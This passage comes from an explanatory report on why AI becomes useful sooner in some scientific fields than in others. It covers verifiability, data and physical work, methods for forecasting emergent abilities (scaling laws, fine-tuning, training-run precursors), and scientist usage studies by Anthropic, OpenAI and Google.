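The tests differ in more than feedback, so the comparison isn't clean. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, while *TasteVal* measures results, so a model with unusual but good taste would do badly on *TASTE* and well on *TasteVal*. *TasteVal* also counts only the computing power that the experiments use. Doing well on set tasks is also only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic judged in September that the same Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

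### Where the explanations come apart

The table compares several kinds of work by whether the results can be checked quickly and cheaply, whether the work requires physical action, and whether the AI has all the information it needs. The entries are rough, but they show which cases can help distinguish between the explanations.

| Kind of work | Cheap check | Physical action | Complete information | Result |
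|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | No | Yes | Solved famous open problems |
| Choosing AI experiments | Yes | No | Mostly | Beat the best human attempts |
| Designing protein binders | Fairly cheap | Yes, by outside laboratories | Mostly | Useful despite many failures |
| Operating a computer, 2025 | Yes | No | Mostly | Far behind other software tasks |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | No | No | Yes | Worse than people |
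| Choosing between safety proposals | No | No | Mostly | Near chance |
| Epoch AI's staff work | No | No | Partly | Below the standard for employees |

Philosophical arguments are the most useful case for examining whether fields cross sooner when their results are easy to check. They require no physical action, all the necessary information is on the page, and models have learned from an enormous amount of philosophical writing. The main thing they lack is a way to determine which arguments are right.

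Operating a computer is the best counterexample to the idea that AI becomes useful sooner where work is easy to check. A program can easily check whether an agent has changed a setting or filled in a form, yet this work was about two years behind. METR mentions clumsy tools as a possible cause, because more than 75% of the failures that OSWorld's researchers sampled involved inaccurate mouse clicks. That may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark where agents can read the text of the page. Either way, a single missing skill can hold back a whole kind of work, even when the results are easy to check.

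Checking who has won is as easy in Go as in chess, but computers surpassed the best people at chess in 1997 and at Go only in 2016, because Go has vastly more possible positions. Easy checking therefore seems to speed up progress without determining how much progress a field needs before AI becomes useful in it.

### Data, hands and context

A rival explanation is that AI improves first where it has the most data to learn from. Battleday and Gershman (2024) argued in *Artificial Intelligence for Science* that almost all of AI's scientific successes until then came from problems that experts had specified in advance and that had large amounts of data. Software and mathematics have huge public archives, but laboratories seldom publish failed experiments.

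Data and checking are hard to separate because, when checking is easy, each attempt that passes can become a training example. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player without learning from human games, which shows that a good check can sometimes replace human data entirely. This may not carry over to biology, which lacks Go's fixed, simple rules.

Comparing programming languages can isolate the effect of data. Some languages have far more public code than others, but tests can check a program's output equally well in any of them. If models do much worse on the same problems in languages with little public code, data matters a great deal even where checking is easy. In biology, a developer could train a model on laboratories' unpublished records, including failures, without giving it any new way to test its answers. A large improvement would favour the data explanation.

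The need for physical work clearly slows AI down in the laboratory, where many beginners with a workable plan still failed at the bench. But it can't explain why agents choose experiments badly, since that choice involves no physical work. It also partly overlaps with slow checking as an explanation, because physical work is usually slow to check. A laboratory could copy the design of *TasteVal* and have the same technicians carry out experiments planned by AI and by experts. If the AI's plans worked as well as the experts' plans, the remaining obstacle would be the physical work. If they did worse, AI would need to plan better experiments, and better robots alone wouldn't be enough.

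Missing context is a stronger alternative explanation in ordinary workplaces. An employee knows what the organisation has already tried, what its customers dislike and which instructions to take literally, and much of this isn't written down. Models' lack of this knowledge could explain part of the gap Naam found between horizons on benchmarks and on work inside OpenAI and Google, as well as some of the models' failures on Epoch AI's tasks.

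An organisation could test whether missing context is holding a model back by giving a skilled outsider the same files and instructions. If the outsider also fails, the task description is probably at fault, and better access to documents and conversations might make the crossing happen much sooner. If the outsider does well, the model lacks something else. METR's human times come from people new to each project, so its software tasks already avoid much of this problem. Missing context therefore can't explain why the models tested on them are worse at scoring philosophical arguments.

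### Problems that suit the model

Fields may also appear to cross at different times because some have more problems that suit current models. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped trying to make Claude work on problems it wasn't good at and let it look for suitable ones. Schwartz then built BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in many sciences, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields.

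At first, many of these connections were technically correct but of little scientific interest. Schwartz had to work with specialists to steer the tools towards questions that mattered in their fields. In terms of the break-even rule, choosing problems that suit the tools raises the success rate but may lower the value of a success.

Theoretical physics shows how much the choice of problem can matter within one field. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes the field as more nebulous than mathematics and more reliant on intuition and on choosing the right approximations, but thinks AI may suit problems with an established framework and a clear goal. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel chose a problem of that sort as a challenge to AI companies, a very long calculation in a simplified theory of particles. Researchers knew how to do the calculation in principle. Claude completed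 it about a month later, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*.

Von Hippel preferred a calculation as the challenge because nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. That is a good reason, but it also means that success is weak evidence about the rest of physics. Schwartz and von Hippel both wrote as guests on Anthropic's website, where readers are more likely to see successful projects than abandoned ones.

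This explanation is compatible with the others, since a problem whose answer is easy to check is one kind of suitable problem. It mainly implies that a field may not cross all at once. A mathematician who can choose from a thousand open questions can find AI extremely useful even if it solves only ten of them, but a chemist whose employer needs one particular answer can't, even if AI could solve the same share of open questions in chemistry.

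To measure how a model's choice of problems affects its success rate, researchers could draw problems at random from a field's open questions before any model has tried them, then compare the model's success rate on those with its rate on problems it picked. Specialists who don't know which group an answer came from could judge how valuable it is. For the Erdős problems, the share of attempted problems that AI solves would be more informative than the number it solves each month, which also rises when people run more agents.

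## Can a crossing be predicted from trends and training data?

We can know why mathematics crossed before laboratory biology without knowing when biology will cross. Researchers have tried to forecast AI progress by extending trends in success rates, using smaller models to predict larger ones, and looking inside models during training for precursors, which are measurable changes that appear before the abilities they help to produce. These methods have worked best for short-range predictions and for tasks that a computer can score. The main studies predict test scores or simple abilities, not when AI will become useful in a scientific field.

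### The dispute over sudden abilities

Developers can predict a new model's training loss fairly well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data, such as the next word fragment in a text. Scaling laws are formulas that describe how loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data. It then predicted, to within 1%, the loss of five more models trained with up to 113 times as much computing power. But a physicist can't tell from the loss alone whether a model will help to analyse an experiment.

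Some abilities don't seem to improve as smoothly as loss does. Jason Wei and colleagues called them emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't. Performance on these tasks stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. If the jumps are real, testing smaller models won't show how well the next model will do on these tasks.

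In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the way models were scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they showed that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the probability a model gives to each correct word fragment rises smoothly.

All-or-nothing scoring works like the ten-step laboratory job described earlier. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the share of answers with all ten steps right jumps from 11% to 60%. An equal rise from 50% to 65% lifts that share only from 0.1% to 1.3%. A model at 50% would usually score zero on a 100-question test, so the test would not show its progress up to that point.

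The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, since one false step invalidates a proof and one bad line can stop a program from running. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task with a break-even success rate of 25%, a ten-step answer becomes worth using when accuracy per step reaches 87%. If checking is slow and the break-even rate is 83%, accuracy per step has to reach 98%. When a wrong step is easy to find and repair, partial credit is closer to what the user gets.

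### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Later work found that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of multiple-choice exam questions by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only after training loss fell below a certain level. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from research since then that well-chosen measures reduce such irregularities but don't eliminate them.

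Chance is part of the explanation. A model starts training with random internal values, set by a number called a seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, some models had learned to handle longer numbers and the rest mostly failed. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size.

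Researchers usually train only one model of each size, which can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose 30% of training runs learn a skill at one size and 70% at the next size up. With one run at each size, researchers will see the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed 49% of the time. They will see the reverse 9% of the time.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created them. They also found two groups in a more realistic setting, where they reset the last part of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others didn't, while a model three times the size consistently relearned how to do so.

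*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a possible cause inside the models. It examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes to see when each model learned to continue a repeated sequence. Some small models never did. All the models of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned earlier on average. The ability always appeared abruptly, together with new attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. Copying these patterns into a version saved just before the ability appeared let that version do most of what the later one could.

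Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were therefore right that a flat score can hide progress, but individual models do learn some abilities suddenly. For such abilities, a forecast based on model size can at best give the chance that a model has learned them. This evidence comes from small models and simple skills, so it is unclear how much luck matters in the largest training runs, which developers can't afford to repeat.

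### Measuring very small success rates

One way to detect progress that a score of zero can hide is to measure more finely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lets a model keep attempting a question until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives an estimate of the success rate, even when that rate is close to one in 100,000.

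They trained a series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. If N is the number of parameters, the success rate p should follow:

p = exp(−c / N^α)

Here c and α depend on the task. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to the small models and extend to a larger one. Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the largest:

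| Task | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Short programs, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% quoted in the abstract is the best of the four results. These predictions also came from fitting a separate curve to each question. Predictions from a single curve for the whole programming test were 9% too high for the first series and 21% too high for the second. Even so, the results are impressive for success rates that might have been rounded to zero in an ordinary test.

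The forecasts didn't reach far ahead, though. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and because training data grew in proportion, it needed about 2.6 times as much computing power. The formula also failed on five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns, where success grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues could fit a more complicated curve to these results afterwards, but they warn that such abilities remain hard to predict.

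The method requires an automatic check that can be run on many attempts, and a task where guessing almost never works. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies ways to estimate low success rates from fewer attempts. An automated laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures for GPT-5, but even that many tests are too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of one in 100,000 from zero. In biology, the method could work for computer-based tasks and simulations, and for individual steps that succeed more often.

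### Forecasting from public models

Another approach uses existing models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 public models' scores on standard benchmarks. They found that three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the differences between models, and that the first, a general ability score, accounted for nearly 80%.

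To predict performance on a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating success on the task to the three combined scores. They fitted it to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The curves accurately predicted when models would become good at tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves.

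Ruan and colleagues also published predictions for models that didn't exist yet, and these held up on 20 models released over the next few months. In a separate test, they predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from the results of weaker models. This is good evidence that scores on simple tests can predict scores on harder ones, although they had very few models left to check the agent predictions against.

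The method needs some models that are already slightly better than chance at the new task, and many models with scores on the same tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tried it on a public collection missing 77% of its scores, where a method designed for incomplete data did better. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the S-shaped curve described leading commercial models' scores on difficult science questions about as well as a more flexible curve did.

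Hardly any data exist for laboratory work. Active Site's trial produced one set of completion rates for people using models from mid-2025. Estimating how those rates rise with the models' general ability would take similar trials with several generations of models.

### Fine-tuning to expose a coming ability

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when models would start to succeed at a task, before any model could do it better than chance. Fine-tuning on examples of the task lets weaker models start to succeed, and more examples let even weaker models do so. The researchers measured how the capability level at which success begins changed as they reduced the number of examples. They then extended that curve to the handful of examples a user might put in a prompt.

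In their equations, a model with training loss L scores:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. With D fine-tuning examples, E = k(ln D)^α + C, where k, α and C are fitted to the results.

They fitted the curves to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, which was at or near chance on four benchmarks, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were accurate. They then removed the strongest versions from the data to see how far ahead the method could predict. The last column of the table converts the results into time, using an estimate that the computing power in large training runs doubles about every nine months, cited in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

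| Benchmark | Extra computing power the forecast could span | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times | 19 months |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 18 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 11 months |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times | 8 months |

A year's warning would be valuable, but these warning times assume that developers improve models only by training larger ones in the same way. The forecasts also predict when a model will first beat chance, which may be long before it is worth using. Forecasts can reach much further once models have some success. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

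Snell and colleagues also attempted a real forecast. None of Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, could do much on a set of difficult programming problems. The team predicted that a version with about 325 billion parameters would start to succeed, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction. The team warns that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. In laboratory work, a shortage of suitable training examples would also be a problem.

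### What later tests found

Two studies from 2025 suggest that forecasts like these work under narrower conditions than the early successes implied. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied widely or showed no trend.

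The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Performance on one set of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices. This is a serious problem for predictions that rely on a trend from someone else's experiment.

The share of tasks that can be forecast may be higher than 39%. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its results lay close to a straight line after a standard transformation. An S-shaped curve could therefore count as irregular, although Ruan and colleagues had extrapolated such curves successfully. Many of the models were also small, and a trend might have appeared in larger ones.

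The other study, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), tested how far ahead pass@k can be forecast. It used eight models and a set of school mathematics problems, and predicted the results of the model trained with the most computing power from those of models trained with less. The forecasts were reliable only if the models they were based on included some trained with at least about a hundredth of the top model's computing power. For 10,000 attempts per problem, the forecasts needed a model trained with about a thirtieth.

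Even the good forecasts were off by about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, whether that rate was for one attempt or 100. If the true rate is 5%, the prediction could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%. This error is unimportant while a model is far from useful, but it could matter near a usefulness threshold.

Most of this research concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but since late 2024 much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability, notes that every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast based only on pretraining would have missed the main cause of the improvement.

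### Extending a trend in success rates

Forecasters outside AI companies rarely know how a model was trained, but they can extend its past results. Suppose successive systems complete 20%, 35% and 50% of a laboratory's data-analysis tasks in three consecutive quarters. Adding another 15 points each quarter would take the success rate above 100% within a year. To avoid this, forecasters can use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

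log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three rates become −1.39, −0.62 and 0, an average rise of about 0.69 per quarter. A rate of 90% corresponds to 2.20, so at that pace it would take 2.20/0.69, or about 3.2, more quarters to reach 90%.

That date is very uncertain. If each rate comes from 100 new tasks, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from 1.9 to 6.5 quarters. The interval is lopsided because underestimating the trend's slope delays the predicted date more than overestimating it by the same amount brings the date forward. With 400 new tasks per quarter, the interval narrows to between 2.4 and 4.4 quarters.

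More tasks won't help if the trend itself changes:

| What happens after the third quarter | Quarters until 90% |
|---|---|
| Log-odds keep rising at the same pace | 3.2 |
| The rise speeds up by half | 2.1 |
| The rise slows by half | 6.3 |
| The pace of real improvement holds, but 8% of the tasks are impossible | 5.0 |

Three measurements are too few to determine which row is right. Trends often change speed, and METR's time-horizon trend sped up considerably after 2023. The last row is a reason to look for faulty tasks early, because they have little effect on the score when it is at 50% but a large effect when it is near 90%.

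The date also depends on which success rate the user needs. At the original pace, this laboratory passed a break-even rate of 25% during the first quarter of the trend. It would reach 83% in another 2.3 quarters and 98% in 5.6. Because the required rate depends on checking time, an error in estimating that time could move the forecast as much as an error in the trend.

Real forecasts have been just as uncertain. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted agents' scores by extending the trend in chatbot ratings, then estimating the benchmark score that goes with each rating. When they tested this method on past data, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 13 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of these tests covered forecasts only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over a year or more.

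| Benchmark and target | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research), level of human experts | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The forecast dates also depend on elicitation. The first two rows assume that developers give agents specialised tools and prompts. With a simple standard setup, the forecast date for SWE-bench Verified is January 2028 instead of March 2026.

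The same method predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 two months earlier, so the forecast was fairly close. But METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass such tests. A forecaster can therefore predict benchmark scores well and still get the date of a crossing wrong.

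### A precursor inside the model

An early warning from within a training run would avoid the need to extend trends from one model to the next. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested such a warning on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Howe tried to predict induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. A model first needs a part that tracks which word fragment came before each position, and Howe used that part as the precursor.

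Howe trained 30 models with identical settings but different seeds. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The models showed the precursor in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean identical orders). The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training needed to learn it.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee a useful warning. An alarm based on training loss also had a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median lead time, the interval between the warning and the event, was only 50 steps because it mostly detected the change as it happened. Lead time therefore has to be measured separately.

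The precursor also predicted the timing fairly precisely. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and it contained the actual step in all 15 of the others. The rule, fixed in advance, then worked in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. Without the precursor, someone who knew the results of earlier runs could have guessed step 6,500 every time and been wrong by at most 900 steps. Using the precursor reduced that error to about 150 steps.

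Halving the speed at which the model learned more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so a fixed warning of 975 steps doesn't hold in every setting. The proportion was roughly constant. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability, so an alarm at step 5,000 implies that the ability will arrive around step 5,950. In a further test with new settings, a range based on this proportion included the step at which the ability arrived in all five runs.

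### Why forecasts need cases where nothing happens

All 30 of those models eventually learned induction, so an alarm that went off at step 5,000 in every run would have warned of every case at least 650 steps ahead. Showing that such an alarm is worthless requires runs in which the model never learns the ability.

Howe therefore trained models that couldn't learn induction. Ten were trained on data without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few. The precursor raised no false alarms in the 15 models. But it had no other use in this simple language, so developing it wouldn't have helped models that couldn't learn induction.

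A harder test used a language in which knowing the previous word fragment helps to predict the next one even without induction. The simple precursor raised false alarms in all 10 runs that couldn't learn induction, because the models had developed it for a different use. Howe's replacement rule required the precursor and an early improvement in copying to appear at the same time. It raised no false alarms in those 10 runs, and it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in runs that did learn induction.

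Zero false alarms in ten runs is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. Howe counts 33 runs without a false alarm across all the experiments when the right rule is used for each language. Even if these are treated as one sample, the rate could still be as high as about 9%. Suppose a developer monitors 100 possible abilities, ten of which will arrive, and the alarm catches all ten. A 2% rate would produce about two false alarms among the other 90, but a 9% rate would produce about eight, so nearly half of all alarms would be false.

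Testing on new runs matters as much as including failures. In a related experiment, one signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed when Howe tried it on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting a change the experimenter had made to the training.

Forecasts from benchmark trends have the same problem. People remember the tests on which AI went from failure to success, and a method fitted only to those will predict that every rising score keeps rising. A fair test would include tasks where progress stalled, such as choosing between AI safety proposals, where newer models did no better than older ones. Forecasters would have to pick the tasks before knowing which would improve. The test should record how early the method predicted actual crossings and how often it predicted one that didn't happen.

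### How far this is from scientific work

Howe's main experiments used two-layer models, artificial languages and a single graphics card. The precursor also appeared before induction in published training checkpoints of larger models from three families. These models still had at most about a billion parameters, and too few runs used the same settings to test whether the precursor could predict when each model would learn induction.

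An alarm of this kind would face further obstacles at a leading AI company. Howe points out that these companies train each large model once and have no matching runs in which an ability can't form. For most abilities that matter, nobody knows the precursor. Induction is a single operation that researchers understand well, whereas choosing a biologist's next experiment probably depends on many abilities, some of which may form after pretraining.

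Even if the method did transfer, it would give little warning. If an ability appeared on day 90 of a training run and the warning came 84% of the way there, a laboratory would have about two weeks' notice. That is enough time to prepare a test, but not to train staff or change procedures. The ability might also be present long before the system is dependable enough to use.

Success on the separate steps of a task may be a more practical early signal for scientific work. A laboratory could measure each step every quarter with the same checks, and publish a dated forecast for the whole task before each new model comes out. It should include some steps that it expects to stay difficult. If the forecasts kept predicting success while one of those steps blocked the work, the laboratory would discover its method's false alarms before relying on one.

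## Do usage records and expert judgement reveal a crossing early?

Few laboratories measure a model's success at each step of their work. But AI companies already have records of what scientists use their models for, and specialists can forecast progress or name problems they think AI can't yet solve. This evidence is available even in fields without a good benchmark. It can mislead, though, because people sometimes use tools that don't help them, and experts have misjudged the timing of AI progress by years.

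### What usage can show

A scientist who tries a model once may only be curious. Returning to it, checking less of its output or giving it larger tasks is better evidence that the model has become useful, because a higher success rate would make each of these worthwhile. Checking less is the most ambiguous of these signs, since people who trust a model too much also check less.

Use can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. In METR's first trial, developers chose to use AI even though it slowed them down, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, an executive had told engineers to double their output. Price also affects use. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) offered 100,000 researchers free access to its best models in July, and within two weeks OpenAI had applications for up to 65,000 places. Scientists'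 use could have jumped that autumn even if the models had not improved.

Fashion and social differences also affect who uses AI. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March, soon after a burst of public discussion about coding agents. Of those surveyed, 81% had tried AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That rate ranged from 39% among economists to 4% among education researchers. People with typically male names were about twice as likely to use agents as people with typically female names, and a gap remained among researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The agents presumably work equally well for both groups, so their ability probably explains little of that gap.

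### Does use follow ability?

In November 2026, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* tested whether scientists use AI most for the tasks it can do best, using 207,049 research sessions with Claude and its coding tool, Claude Code, from August and September. To protect privacy, a language model read the sessions and labelled each by field and research task. Anthropic then compared how much people used Claude for each task with a score, also based on a language model's judgement, for how capable AI should be at it.

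Tasks with higher scores did get more use. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, the top fifth of tasks by score got two to four times as much use as the time scientists spend on them would predict. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, got almost no use.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
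|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who rated generating ideas and gathering data as the most important activities but used Claude relatively little for either. As Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out, use corresponded more closely to AI's capabilities than to researchers' priorities. Low use of AI for an important task may therefore be a sign that AI isn't yet good enough at it.

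The capability scores are a language model's ratings, not measured success rates. The model may rate a task highly because it has read about people using AI for it, in which case the score would partly measure use. A stronger test would have specialists grade models' work on a sample of tasks before and after a new release, then check whether use rose most on the tasks where grades improved.

The labels were also imperfect. On 5,000 artificial transcripts, the labelling model identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. The overall correlations barely changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions with confident labels, so the broad pattern is probably sound. But errors could hide a crossing in a narrow task. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves a particular task, and the model labels 69% of these correctly but wrongly gives the same label to one in 1,000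 of the other sessions. If real use of AI for that task doubled, the number of sessions with that label would rise by only about 41%.

One remedy is to compare labels with what happened in the session. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code contained code changes. This check wouldn't work for a conversation about which experiment to run, because the software doesn't record what happens in the laboratory.

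### How much scientists check

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study also from November, comes closest to measuring whether scientists check AI output less. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's free plan. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise.

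If this rate fell over time, it could mean that the answers had improved. But a scientist who doesn't follow up may have checked the answer elsewhere or given up on it. The rate can also stay level while the model gets better, because scientists may respond by giving it harder work:

| | Follow-ups on easy requests | Follow-ups on hard requests | Share of requests that are hard | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
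| Older model | 20% | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| Better model | 15% | 40% | 75% | 34% |

In this invented example, scientists follow up less often on both kinds of request, but the overall follow-up rate rises. A study would have to track requests of similar difficulty to see the improvement.

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that AI made them nearly twice as fast. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45% said the time they spent checking and correcting its answers limited its value. It also quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people judge their own productivity badly, especially if they are enthusiastic about AI. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own productivity in this way.

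### Time saved and ideas left untested

The third study, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, came out in September. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) applied a series of filters to 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models to pick out the scientific ones. They also surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day.

The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI's output. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it saves a little over five. The survey may also overrepresent frequent users, because it recruited people through online panels.

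About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. These answers may be more reliable than the estimate of hours saved, because respondents didn't have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The backlog could have grown because AI became useful for generating hypotheses before it became useful for testing them, or because AI produced many weak hypotheses that weren't worth testing.

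All three companies studied their own products and benefit from evidence that scientists rely on them. Each company also sees only part of what a scientist does. If a chemist switches from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's records show a decline and Anthropic's show growth, though the chemist relies on AI as much as before. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most usage data, and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data. The three companies' studies broadly agree, which is some reassurance. They find heavy use for work with text, code or data and less progress on physical work.

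### Why one snapshot can't date a crossing

If many scientists used AI for data analysis in August 2026, they could have started one month earlier or two years earlier. Dating a crossing requires measurements from before and after it.

Totals measured repeatedly can still mislead, because they can rise when more people join, even if the models are no more useful to each person. OpenAI (2026) reported that weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced science and mathematics rose by 47% during 2025, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. New users could explain that rise. OpenAI counted nearly 1.3 million weekly users on these topics in January 2026, which is only about six messages per person per week.

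Shares have a different problem, because they must add up to 100%, so a task's share can fall even when people use Claude for it more. If scientists doubled their use of Claude for gathering data and tripled their use for everything else, data gathering's share of sessions would fall from 11.5% to 8%.

A better study would ask the same people the same questions every month or quarter, and record which models they used and who paid. It would also label old and new sessions with the same version of the labelling model, because a change in labelling can look like a change in behaviour. Following the same people reduces the number needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regular use from 20% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of two separate surveys. If they asked the same people twice, and 7% had started using AI regularly and 2% had stopped, about 280 people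 would be enough.

Anthropic has followed up its survey of social scientists. Its *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), published in December, found that regular use of coding agents had doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October. Those two measurements can't show when in the seven months the change happened, or whether it was sudden.

The same study included a randomised trial, which helps separate the tool's effect from differences between people who adopt it and people who don't. Anthropic recruited researchers who weren't yet using coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code. Those 400 became more likely than a control group to use AI for analysis (42% against 35%) and for checking whether their results held under different assumptions (39% against 28%). When the free months ended, 31% paid for the tool, which is better evidence that they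 found it useful than free use.

Six months after the trial began, people given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers. In the spring survey, people who had chosen to use agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in their discipline and career stage. Much of that difference may therefore reflect who adopts agents early. But six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, and the trial excluded the keenest users, who may benefit most.

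OpenAI could make a similar comparison in other sciences, since it decided to choose the first 10,000 members of its free plan by lottery. Winning and losing applicants should be alike on average, so a later difference in their work would probably be due to the free access.

### Forecasts by experts

Experts can forecast a crossing before it happens, whereas usage records cover the past. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon on software tasks like METR's would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. The long-term trend alone implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra made a higher forecast because growth might have sped up.

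By 5 March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents' horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, which made it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

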